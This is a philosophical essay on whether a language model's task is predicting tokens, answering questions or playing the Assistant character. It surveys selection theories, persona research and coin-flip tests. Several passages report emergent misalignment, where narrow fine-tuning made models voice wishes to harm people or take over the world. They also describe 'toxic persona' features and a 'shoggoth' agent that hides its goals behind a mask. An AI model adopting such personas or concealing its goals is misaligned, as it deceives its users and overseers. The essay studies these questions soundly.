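If the environment determines the task, we need to know what a language model's environment is. It could be at least three things: the text the model learned from, the people or programs that graded its replies in post-training, or the people who use it now. Usually the same reply suits all three. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a case in which it doesn't. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and the news is slow to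 spread. A network trained before the move still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", which is still a good prediction of what most people write but is now a wrong answer.

The network computes the same function as before, but the world is different, as in Shagrir and Bechtel's imagined world of spiky objects. The function still suits predicting text but no longer suits answering this question. A grader who hadn't heard that the Polish government had moved would approve of "Warsaw", but a user sending it a letter needs "Kraków".

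The user's purpose also affects which sampling rule is best. Suppose a network gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.7 and divides the rest among other cities. A program that imitates human writing should choose "Warsaw" 70% of the time, but a program meant to answer correctly should choose it every time. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, prove that random sampling is right for imitation if the network's probabilities are accurate, and find that retrieving information and generating creative text favor different rules. So even perfect predictions don't determine what the whole system is for.

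### Selection, design and use

Philosophers of biology can choose among such candidates by appealing to teleological function, which is what a thing is supposed to do, as opposed to everything it happens to do. On one influential family of theories, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favored it. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart that can't pump is defective, but a silent heart that pumps well is not. An artifact may instead get its function from its designer's intentions or from its use, as when someone uses a stone as a paperweight.

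If using a network for a task is enough to make that task its function, then a language model has the function of answering questions whenever someone wants an answer from it, and it has as many functions as its users have purposes. This view easily allows several correct descriptions of one network, but it makes answering questions no more the network's own task than holding down paper is the task of a stone used as a paperweight. Theories based on selection are more promising because they define a network's function by what made the network the way it is.

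Williams applies a theory of this kind by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. On Shea's account, an outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped establish the behavior through natural selection, the system's own survival or learning from feedback. A language model gets this feedback in training. Pretraining rewards predicting whatever the text contains, including falsehoods, so Williams concludes that a base model has the task of producing probable text. Human graders who rank replies can reject a false one because it is false, so an assistant trained on their rankings can have the further task of giving true answers.

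Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) had argued for much the same conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish a network's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. Developers give the network questions that have only one true answer, and people rank its replies by norms that include truthfulness, so success in training depends partly on how the world is. A network that later produces a falsehood has therefore failed at one of its functions, even if the falsehood was probable. In a later Brains Blog post on the paper, they still rely mainly on this argument. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough, for example when a model learning to predict legal moves in a board game comes to track the positions of the pieces.

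*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the opposite view of training, claiming that "from start to finish, LLMs are trained to predict tokens". That is true of a base model, but not of an assistant whose last stages of training scored whole replies. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a harder problem, arguing that this later training directs a network toward human beliefs and not toward the world itself. For example, if Poland moved its capital, graders who thought it was still Warsaw would reinforce the answer "Warsaw".

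This problem is more serious for some kinds of training than for others. When graders believe that a city is a country's capital, they usually believe it because it is true, so the fact still helps explain why the network learned the answer. When a program checks the network's reply by multiplying 347 by 28, the check doesn't depend on anyone's belief about the product. The case that the network's function is to answer truthfully is therefore strongest in mathematics, and weakest where graders can't easily check a reply and have to judge it by how convincing it sounds.

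### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, defend the task description against people who think that language models *only* predict tokens. They point out that the hardware is doing linear algebra, so the most austere description would be that a language model just crunches numbers. Hardly anyone says this, they think, because developers gave the network an objective about tokens and adjusted it according to its success. But developers later adjusted it for answering questions, giving advice and making jokes. Anyone who appeals to training to justify saying that the network predicts tokens should therefore accept that it also does these other tasks.

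This works against an opponent who gives that reason, but it doesn't show that "crunches numbers" is false. Marr would put number crunching at a lower level. It is also unclear where the steps should end. Companies adjust their assistants to keep customers, so by the same reasoning keeping customers might be a function of the network. Grzankowski and colleagues mention training for answers that satisfy the user and sound agreeable, and a pleasant falsehood can do both. The history of training supports "answers questions" over "pleases people" only to the extent that pleasant falsehoods did worse during training.

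To explain how a function can change, Grzankowski and colleagues compare two household products. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. When children began to play with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and improved it for play by adding colors and molds. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people now use it to lubricate things and remove rust, but the company seems to have left the basic product much as it was. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that Play-Doh became a toy, while WD-40 is still a water displacer that happens to lubricate well. They think a language model resembles Play-Doh because post-training modifies it for its new uses.

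Their verdict on WD-40 is open to doubt. Suppose the company keeps making the same liquid mainly because people buy it for squeaky hinges. Lubrication then helps explain why WD-40 is still sold, and on a theory like Shea's, helping a thing persist can be enough to make an effect one of its functions. Selection can also preserve an old trait, unchanged, because of a new effect. Redesign is good evidence that a thing has gained a function, but a thing may gain one without being redesigned.

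A base model that people merely prompt to answer questions looks like WD-40. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022) describes how to set one up. A developer writes a hidden passage that introduces a conversation between a user and BOT, "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and includes some sample questions with their answers. When a user asks which country is south of Rwanda, the program adds the question to the end of the passage, and the network continues with BOT's reply, "Burundi is south of Rwanda". The weights haven't changed, so by the standard of Grzankowski and colleagues the network is still just a predictor. But somebody wrote the hidden passage, and perhaps rewrote it several times, to get good answers, so the network and passage together are more like Play-Doh.

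Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a prompt can give even the network itself a temporary function. They argue that the examples in the prompt set a standard of success, and they cite work that likens learning from examples to gradient descent. This is less convincing than their argument from post-training. The examples influence the reply, but nothing then checks the reply against the facts and strengthens whatever produced a correct one, so this is a kind of learning that doesn't select for true answers.

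A better reason to hesitate over the comparison with WD-40 is that developers may already be refining the network for answering. They are doing so if they test candidate base models on factual questions and choose the training text or the architecture partly by the scores. Although the loss function would still be defined only over tokens, the history relevant to selection theories would include the answers.

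### Baseball, baking and genes

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that we lose explanations if we describe models only as predicting tokens. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. The first can answer a question about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not one about how to whisk an egg. Both models predict tokens, so prediction alone can't explain why they differ in which questions they can answer.

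That is true, but the objective description includes the text as well as the loss, and the two models learned from different text. The task description makes the difference easier to state, because "questions about baseball" groups sentences that may have few words in common. Still, a base model trained only to predict baseball text would show the same pattern of knowledge, so the example doesn't show that answering is either model's function.

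Grzankowski and colleagues' other comparison is with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams proposed and Richard Dawkins made popular. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes. They object that a genome has to work as a whole. Some "selfish" genetic elements spread by making extra copies of themselves, even though they disrupt the genome, and a biologist can understand this conflict only by recognizing selection at both levels. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the units that are copied, from interactors, the larger units whose success in their environment determines which replicators spread. Tokens would correspond to genes, and sentences and paragraphs to organisms.

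In pretraining, however, the two levels can't come into conflict. The probability that a network gives to a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens, so

$$-\log p_\theta(w_2, \ldots, w_{T+1} \mid w_1) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \ldots, w_t)$$

The left side is the loss on the whole passage, and the right side is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so training a network to predict tokens already trains it to predict paragraphs. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimizing the next-token loss leads to models whose text cannot be statistically distinguished from the training text by tests with limited computing power. A network's ability to write a coherent paragraph is therefore not evidence that it has a function beyond prediction.

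The comparison with biology fits post-training better than pretraining. A reward for a whole reply can count against a token that was very probable in context, as "changed" was in the decoded message about a chanting crowd. Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that evolution resembles a learner that tries out responses and gives more weight to the successful ones. Training on rewards works roughly like this, but in pretraining the network never tries out a token, and the loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token in the text.

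They conclude from the comparison with genes that language models are both next-token predictors and "token network mapping devices", which learn how tokens are related across long stretches of text. This conclusion is more modest than the one they draw from Play-Doh. In Marr's terms, mapping the relations between tokens seems to be part of the algorithm for predicting them.

### Does Shanahan disagree?

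Grzankowski and colleagues quote Shanahan as their main opponent. Shanahan responds to the suggestion that a network that solves unfamiliar reasoning problems must be doing more than predicting the next token. He replies that next-token prediction is, as "an engineering fact", what a language model does. On his view, someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply, just as "little star" is a good reply to "Twinkle twinkle". Only the first reply states a fact about the world, but Shanahan thinks this difference matters only to the people involved.

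Shanahan doesn't think that post-training changes much. Given the prompt "Boris Frump is a", about an imaginary politician, a base model might continue with praise or an insult. After post-training, it might continue with "well-known politician", because it now predicts which words are likely to follow, given that raters would approve of them. This same prediction, about a hypothetical judge, can replace the reward in the mathematics of post-training. Shanahan calls the new distribution "slightly skewed", which was reasonable in 2022 but is less so for a reasoning model with long training on rewards.

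Shanahan also thinks the finished network matters more than the process that produced it. With an astronomical number of raters and enough time, preference training could start from random tokens and end with a network much like one that learned from text. Even if the two networks were identical, a theory based on selection would give them different functions. Many defenders of such theories accept this, just as they accept that a heart-shaped lump formed by chance would have no function even if it pumped blood.

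Shanahan can accept all this without rejecting the task description. The same paper explains how to turn a language model into a question-answering system by adding a program and a prompt. It denies that such a system really has beliefs or intends to tell anyone anything, but a system could lack both and still have the task of answering questions. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan disowns the reductionist reading and would now say that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it. The note also distinguishes the bare network, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, from a chatbot, which has behavior.

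Shanahan can therefore agree that a chatbot answers questions. The remaining dispute is whether post-training makes answering questions a function of the network inside the chatbot. The word "more" adds little to that dispute. Signing a contract involves no more than moving a pen, but a person can move the pen perfectly well and still fail to sign, for instance by writing the wrong name. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly calls "next-token predictor" accurate for the mechanism but misleading as a complete account.

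### The frog and the fly

Biologists and philosophers have long had to describe traits that do one thing by doing another. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that the frog's visual signal is wrong when it snaps at a pellet, because the signal is supposed to lead to food, and only the snaps that caught food helped the frog's ancestors survive. Karen Neander disagreed, arguing that the visual system did its job of detecting small, dark, moving things, and that the snap failed because the pellet wasn't food. Shea's account is closer to Millikan's on this point.

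Both sides can accept that the functions form a chain. In an example of Neander's, a genetic change alters the hemoglobin of some antelope, which increases the oxygen they take up, which lets them live on higher ground, which helps them to reproduce. Selection favored the change for all of these effects, so all of them can count as its functions. The frog likewise feeds itself by catching flies, and catches flies by detecting small dark things. Neander thought that the lower links in the chain, such as detecting small dark things, best describe what a particular part contributes, since the visual system isn't malfunctioning when the frog snaps at a pellet.

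Coelho Mollo and Millière's distinction between proximate and ultimate functions suggests the same structure for language models. The network answers the question by predicting tokens, and helps the user by answering the question. "Warsaw", after the move to Kraków, is like the pellet in that the prediction succeeds but the answer fails. If this is right, predicting and answering are both functions of one network, and a pluralist can accept both without conflict. Neander's approach would favor prediction as the network's own contribution, while Millikan's, which is based on what the user of a signal needs from it, would favor answering.

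The first difficulty with this chain is that it runs the other way in pretraining. Pretraining reinforced only probable text, so if a base model works out which city is the capital, it does so to predict text. Williams imagines a network that starts from the true capital but gives a different answer, because the text so far seems to come from someone who is bad at geography. This network finds the true capital as a means of predicting the text.

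The other difficulty is that a finished assistant may not be predicting anything. It still outputs a probability for every token, but after training on rewards, a probability of 0.97 for "Warsaw" needn't mean that 97% of writers would write that next. If people started writing "Kraków" as a joke, a predictor of their text should switch to "Kraków", but an assistant should keep answering "Warsaw" even if it learned of the joke. The assistant produces tokens with machinery it inherited from a predictor, but it doesn't follow that it answers by predicting.

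How much of the older function survives probably depends on the training. If training penalizes moving away from the base model as well as rewarding good answers, it continues to favor a network that resembles a text predictor. In that case, feathers may be a better comparison than the frog. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped them fly, and in many birds they still do both, although keeping warm is not how birds fly.

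## Is the network playing a character?

A network trained as an assistant might still predict what one particular speaker would say, even when it no longer predicts what most people would write. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a novelist could have a well-informed character name Kraków as the capital even if most readers still said Warsaw. In the character description, the network corresponds to the novelist and the Assistant to the well-informed character.

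### From simulators to the Assistant

The idea took shape in 2022 and 2023. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist, argued that a language model has to infer the beliefs and goals of a text's author to predict the text. The pseudonymous writer janus described base models as "simulators". *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) summarizes that view as saying that the network can run any character latent in its training data but has no identity of its own. Shanahan and two colleagues then applied the idea to chatbots, calling it role play. In their account, as explained in *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026), the model maintains many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation goes on.

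The network's prediction is then a weighted average over characters, just as it is a weighted average over tasks when a prompt mixes several tasks. Suppose the text so far makes it 90% likely that the speaker is a geography teacher, who would say "Kraków" with probability 0.95, and 10% likely that the speaker is a careless pupil, who would say it with probability 0.2. The network then gives "Kraków" a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. On this view, the network can be called a predictor and also be said to play characters, because the 0.875 is both a prediction of the next word and an average over the characters who might be speaking.

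Marks and colleagues extend this to post-trained assistants. In their persona selection model, the network learns personas in pretraining, and post-training acts as evidence about which of them is the Assistant. Training on a response makes the personas that would have given it more probable and the others less probable. The result is still a distribution over personas, which the conversation narrows further. On this view, to predict how an AI assistant will behave, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

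Marks and colleagues distinguish the network from the Assistant, the character whose lines it writes, and both from the "AI assistant", the whole system that a company builds this way. Beliefs and goals belong to the character. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one story in which a man called David gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job. It makes sense to call David ambitious, but the network didn't want the job.

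Marks and colleagues also claim less than their model's name might suggest. In their model, post-training can teach new skills, and the Assistant can vary from one context to another. They leave open whether the character explains everything an AI assistant does.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The persona selection model was partly a response to results from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests. In conversations unrelated to code, its replies then included statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In a related experiment, a model was trained to use archaic names for birds. Its answers to other questions then read as if they had been written in the 19th century, including one that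 gave the number of US states as 38.

If training is evidence about a character, these results are less strange. Suppose the network initially assigns probability 0.98 to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 0.015 to a careless one and 0.005 to a malicious one, and that these characters would insert a security hole unasked 0.1%, 5% and 50% of the time, respectively. A single example of an unrequested hole raises the probability of the malicious character from 0.005 to about 0.59. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have supplied it, so the example would not have changed these probabilities. This is consistent with the finding that a model trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts that asked for it, didn't become broadly misaligned.

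The numbers in this example are invented, and one could object that a supporter can always invent numbers that fit. Careless programmers greatly outnumber malicious ones in real life. If the careless character starts at 0.5 instead, the malicious one ends at only about 0.09, which is still eighteen times its starting value of 0.005. With those numbers, a model that stayed almost harmless would also have seemed to confirm the theory. The theory predicts the direction of the change whenever malicious people are likelier than average to do what the training rewards. It doesn't predict the size, which makes it weaker than a theory that predicted how often the model would misbehave.

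### Characters inside the network

Researchers have also looked for the characters in the network's activations. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after narrow training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. According to Marks and colleagues, one feature controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other. Strengthening it made the bad behavior more common, and weakening it made the behavior less common. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature.

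Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in activation space, which they called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to the activations produced the corresponding trait. Prompts and fine-tuning shifted activations along the same directions, so the two seem to use some of the same mechanisms to change the character.

Lu and colleagues produced the fullest map of the roles a model can play, in a study Anthropic describes on its website. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to adopt 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the Assistant's average and that of the other roles. In all three models, this axis lined up with the direction along which the roles' activations varied most. Consultants and analysts were at the Assistant's end, and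 ghosts and hermits were at the other.

The base models the researchers examined had a very similar axis, associated with therapists, consultants and coaches, so post-training doesn't seem to have created it. Pushing the post-trained models away from the Assistant's end made them more likely to take on other identities, and some invented a human name and years of professional experience. The models could also drift away from that end during long conversations, without any outside interference. They stayed close to it while helping with code but drifted when users discussed their emotional troubles or pressed the model about its nature.

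This is better evidence than a courteous tone, because the researchers changed something inside the network and the character changed with it. The experiments on task vectors supported the idea of a task variable in the same way. But a direction for "evil" represents a single trait, and a character is more than a handful of traits. Marks and colleagues also caution that the features a network reuses from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, which would lead researchers to find a disproportionate number of them. Other studies have found features that exist only after post-training, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.

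### Learning habits from stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests the theory by fine-tuning models on short stories in which every character is human, then holding ordinary conversations with the Assistant. In some of the stories, a helpful person starts to give subtly harmful advice after someone insults him. Only 100 of the 6,000 stories used to train GPT-4.1 followed this pattern. After training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate for rude users was below 1%.

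A second experiment put helpful and dismissive characters in the same set of stories. When told not to do something, the helpful characters would, for example, start talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When instructed to be dismissive, it picked up the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters' habit. Some of the similarities that affected copying were harder to guess. When the characters differed only in the university on their mugs and sweatshirts, the Assistant copied those from elite universities 49.6% of the time and the others 21.7%.

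We would expect the preference for similar characters if the network places the Assistant among the people it has read about. But the Assistant is never identified as a character in the stories, so they aren't evidence about who the Assistant is. Pretraining is also unlikely to have supplied a helpful persona who responds to "don't" with a remark about bees. The researchers suggest instead that the network has learned what follows a certain internal state, and that a chat with the Assistant puts the network into a similar state.

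A defender of the persona selection model could reply that the network has learned something about helpful people in general and applied it to the Assistant. This is reasonable, but the word "selection" may not fit, because training seems able to attach a new habit to a type of character. The finished Assistant may then be a character that nobody could have found in the original text.

### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

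If the network plays the Assistant, it may or may not also have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. It is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could drop the mask in an unfamiliar situation. At the other end, the network is like an operating system, or like the laws of physics in a simulated world. It runs the Assistant, but only the characters have goals.

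An intermediate view is that post-training builds a router, a fairly simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run. If a company rewards a model for keeping users in conversation, the network might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch to a livelier persona. The system as a whole would then tend to prolong conversations, even though none of the personas would be trying to.

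These views are rivals, unlike "predictor" and "character", and they can lead to different predictions about the same network. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or a router might switch it to Bob, who is telling the truth. A follow-up question about 2022 could distinguish the two cases, since only Alice could answer it. A detector for lying characters should also respond to Alice but not to Bob.

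Some observations count against the strongest version of the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and completed the file. Marks and colleagues say that post-trained models usually behave like this outside a dialogue and show no more sign of coherent goals than base models do. But an agent that hid its goals would look the same, so this is evidence only against an agent whose goals normally show in its behavior.

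Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences that all the characters share. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict how much it liked each task. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's preferences. When they prompted the model to be evil, its preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, but the probe, trained only on the Assistant, predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. Moving the activations along the probe's direction also changed the choices of all six other personas, raising the probability of choosing the favored task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average.

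So the direction seems to represent something like "good, according to whoever is speaking". If a single agent were playing every persona, one might expect its preferences to appear in all of them, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this. The result favors the simulator view, though not decisively, because a correlation of 0.24 leaves most of the evil persona's preferences unexplained, and a hidden agent might have no preferences about these particular tasks.

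Another argument for the character view comes from how networks learn. Pretraining builds machinery for modeling people with goals, and further training tends to adapt existing machinery, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Marks and colleagues therefore expect post-training to reuse personas more readily than it builds a new agent. But they point out that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess and Go players from random weights, with no human examples and so no characters to reuse. The argument may therefore weaken as a model receives more reinforcement learning.

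### The coin-flip test

The most direct challenge to the neutral simulator is a short test by Marks and colleagues. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and ask for one of two tasks depending on the result. In one version, heads meant calculating the chance that two dice add up to 7, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just after the user says the coin "came up", so the network has to supply the user's next word rather than the Assistant's.

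Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Marks and colleagues repeated the test with 50 messages, pairing each of five tasks the model liked with each of five it disliked and assigning heads to each task in turn. They rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to add up to 1. Sonnet 4.5 gave much more probability to the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

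A predictor's forecast of a coin flip shouldn't depend on which task each side selects. If the coin were real, the ideal prediction would be 0.5, and the cross-entropy for that word would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Rescaled to sum to 1, 88% and 1% become about 0.989 and 0.011, which gives a cross-entropy of about 2.25. The base model doesn't make this lopsided prediction even though it was trained on the same stories, so the prediction can't be explained by the coin usually sparing the city in stories. Post-training must have changed the network's predictions of what a user will say, although standard post-training doesn't train it to predict users' words.

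The result therefore counts against the strict claim that a finished assistant is still a pure predictor with better information about one character. It helps less in choosing among the other views, because each can explain it. If the network has goals of its own, they may have come to match the Assistant's and affect whatever it writes. A router might run an Assistant-like persona even during the user's turn. On the operating-system view, the cause could be leakage, in which the Assistant's traits spread to every character the network plays. Marks and colleagues also mention a narrative explanation, in which the network has learned to tell stories that go the way the Assistant would like.

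In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the test on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 messages that balanced the order of the tasks and the roles of heads and tails. Base models mostly gave the harmless outcome a probability near 50%. The finished models generally favored the harmless task, and larger ones favored it more strongly, though one small Gemma model leaned slightly the other way. Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 83%.

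Nguyen could also see when the bias arose, because the developers of OLMo 3.1 had released copies of the model from each stage of training. In the 32B chat version, the bias was absent after instruction tuning and appeared when the model learned from preferences between replies. A parallel version, OLMo 3 Think, learned from comparisons between good and bad reasoning and never developed the bias. The bias therefore probably arose because someone judged the Assistant's conduct, not because of the training method as such.

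The bias also changed when the Assistant changed. Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 54%, but only about 42–43% after fine-tuning on reckless advice about extreme sports or money, which made the Assistant misaligned. The users in the fine-tuning data had made ordinary, harmless requests, so the model had no new reason to expect malicious users. Nguyen also found that the bias tended to be largest for the harmful tasks the Assistant disliked most.

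These results make it hard to explain the bias as something the network learned about users. As Nguyen admits, they don't show whether a character has leaked or the predictor itself has acquired preferences. Nguyen suggests repeating the test on models trained to have other distinct personalities, to see whether the bias changes with the personality. If it does, that would be evidence against a network with fixed goals behind the character, but training could still have changed the network's preferences along with the character's.

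### From playing to acting

Asvin G. and Lindsey think the theater comparison may become less accurate as post-training continues. During pretraining, a base model's outputs never affect its later inputs, whereas every word a finished assistant produces becomes part of its input. The assistant might therefore come to treat its outputs as actions, which Asvin G. and Lindsey call "enaction" as opposed to simulation.

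To look for this, the researchers measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of the predictions of five post-trained models. Each model answered the same 20 prompts and then read all the models' answers. Every model's entropy was lower on its own answers than on those of any other model. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. It also appeared when the models played pirates or scientists, but for Llama 3.1 70B entropy was lowest in its default role as the Assistant.

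Some of this may simply be because text that a network has written itself is easy for it to predict. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that even a base model becomes more certain after a run of unsurprising words. Their stronger evidence is that a finished model, given an open-ended prompt, had largely planned its topic before it wrote its first word, and became less certain when the researchers made it begin on a different one. A novelist can also plan what a character will say. But if the network is deciding what to say next, "predicts what the Assistant would say" is a strained description of it, much like saying that people predict their own remarks.

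### Is it a computational-level description?

In Marr's terms, the "what" of the character description is to produce what a character would say next, and the "why" depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the "why" rests on a fact about the world, as it does in the theory of stereo vision. Most speakers have fairly stable knowledge and habits, so a network that infers who is speaking can predict the rest of the speech. This method would fail if people changed personality with every word. In pretraining, the character description supports the objective description, because the network identifies characters to predict text.

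After post-training, the reason is that developers want an assistant who is helpful and honest. But the meaning of "what the Assistant would say" is now less clear. If it means whatever the network writes in the Assistant's turn, the description can't be false, and it explains no more than the claim that the network computes $p_\theta$. We need a way to identify the character apart from the network's replies, as Shakespeare's text identifies Hamlet apart from any one performance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is one candidate, and the helpful professionals near the Assistant's end of the axis are another.

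With a standard like that, the network can make mistakes in playing its part. Marks and colleagues compare errors such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be ignorant, or may not know the right temperature. Marks and colleagues attribute many of the Assistant's strangest mistakes to the network's limits as an author. This is plausible for arithmetic, but the theory is hard to refute if its supporters can blame bad writing for every reply that doesn't fit the character. The explanation is more convincing when other evidence shows that the network lacks the relevant knowledge or skill.

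It can also be unclear which system the description is about. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Something has a quasi-belief if it behaves as if it had a belief, whether or not it really has one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates Chalmers considers for the quasi-agent: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of it, and a thread that connects the steps of a conversation. Chalmers chooses the thread.

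This is attractive because one network can take part in thousands of conversations at once. If a user says her name is Maria, the replies in her conversation will soon show a quasi-belief that she is called Maria, but replies in the other conversations won't, even though the weights are the same. A thread can be real even though no single machine contains it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on many machines. Congdon thinks the search for a physical location fails.

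The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that there is any lasting character in a conversation. Ten replies may come from ten data centers, with only a written record to connect them. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, each of whom has read the notes. Keeling and Street reply that copies of one model are exact duplicates, so a better comparison is a second doctor with all the first one's memories and dispositions. They also think that the user and the network create characters together, like two players in a game of *Dungeons & Dragons*, and that these characters don't exist inside the network. In their view, the characters are real because we need them to predict how the conversation will go.

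Chalmers's view and Keeling and Street's view both pose a problem for a simple kind of pluralism. If "is helpful" and "thinks the user is called Maria" are true of a thread, or of something the user and network create together, they aren't further descriptions of the network. "Plays the Assistant" can still describe the network, because the network does the playing. That description could be true even if Birch is right about the character, just as an actor can play Hamlet although Hamlet doesn't exist.

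## Does the right description depend on who is asking and why?

Each of the four descriptions is useful to different people. An engineer watching a training run thinks about cross-entropy, and a researcher taking a network apart looks for a function. A user wants an answer, and someone worried about how an assistant will behave next month asks about its character. A perspectivalist holds that what the network computes depends partly on these interests. But philosophers use "perspective" for several different claims, some of which don't make the truth of a description depend on anyone's interests.

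### Kinds of question

McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, argues that Marr's scheme conflates scale with context. Differences of scale separate a system's layers. In a computer, logic gates carry out machine instructions, which carry out a program in a language such as Lisp, which does a company's accounts. The number of such layers in a system is an empirical matter, and there is no reason to expect three. Context can change what a part is, even when its size and shape stay the same. An air valve in a carburetor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them.

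McClamrock therefore treats Marr's levels as three kinds of question that we can ask at every scale: what steps a process goes through, what its parts contribute to the system around them, and what carries out the simplest steps. For a language model, the scales might be an attention head, a forward pass, a whole reply and a conversation. The question about contribution could have several correct answers, such as "a set of probabilities" for the forward pass and "an answer" for the reply. A monist can accept them all, since they concern systems of different sizes.

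Context can also change while the scale stays the same. During training, a forward pass produces a prediction for the optimizer to score, and in a chat it contributes to an answer. A monist can accept this too, because what a part does may depend on its surroundings without depending on who is observing it. For example, a valve can be a choke until a mechanic moves it and a throttle afterwards, but its position relative to the jets is the same for every observer.

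Bechtel and Shagrir also call the levels perspectives, and for them the computational perspective is the one that looks outward. They describe a network in the brainstem that receives signals for the eye's velocity and produces signals for its position. If the eye starts at position $E(0)$ and moves with velocity $v$, its position at time $t$ is

$$E(t) = E(0) + \int_0^t v(s)\,ds$$

An eye that turns right at 20 degrees per second for half a second ends up 10 degrees further right. The neurons integrate velocity because the eye's position is the integral of its velocity, a fact one could not learn from the neurons alone. Researchers can be wrong about the task, so their interests don't decide whether a description is true.

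Bechtel and Shagrir also note that researchers use "computational level" for two different projects. Marr wanted to find the function a system actually computes, while Bayesian modelers work out the function it *should* compute and assume the system comes close. For a language model, the first project leads to $p_\theta$ and the second to the ideal predictor of text, so two researchers could give these different answers without disagreeing.

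### Where one level ends

Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, finds Marr's scheme useful for language models but says that drawing the boundaries "tends to be a choice that needs to be argued for". A longer online version puts many descriptions at the top level. The candidates for a model's goal include modeling how meanings are related in text, following instructions or users' preferences, and doing whatever task someone has requested. The top level also includes next-token prediction with a loss to minimize, and explanations that treat the model as an agent with beliefs and aims. Angelou hesitantly adds scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power.

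Angelou places the trained model at the algorithmic level, alongside the algorithms that trained it, but leaves open whether training and use need separate treatment. They probably do, since the training process and the trained network are different systems.

Ku and colleagues also find that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. They find that resource-rational analysis, which looks for the best use of limited computing power, blurs the line between algorithm and computational theory. For example, a researcher might use it to work out how many extra tokens a model should generate before it answers. The number of tokens is part of the procedure, but the reason for choosing that number is the kind Marr assigned to computational theory.

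If the boundary between the computational and algorithmic levels is partly a choice, monists gain less by classifying multiplication as part of the algorithm for predicting text. The network still multiplies, and the classification only changes whether that fact counts against monism. Monists therefore need a reason to draw the boundary there other than that it leaves only one computational-level description.

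### Choosing a function

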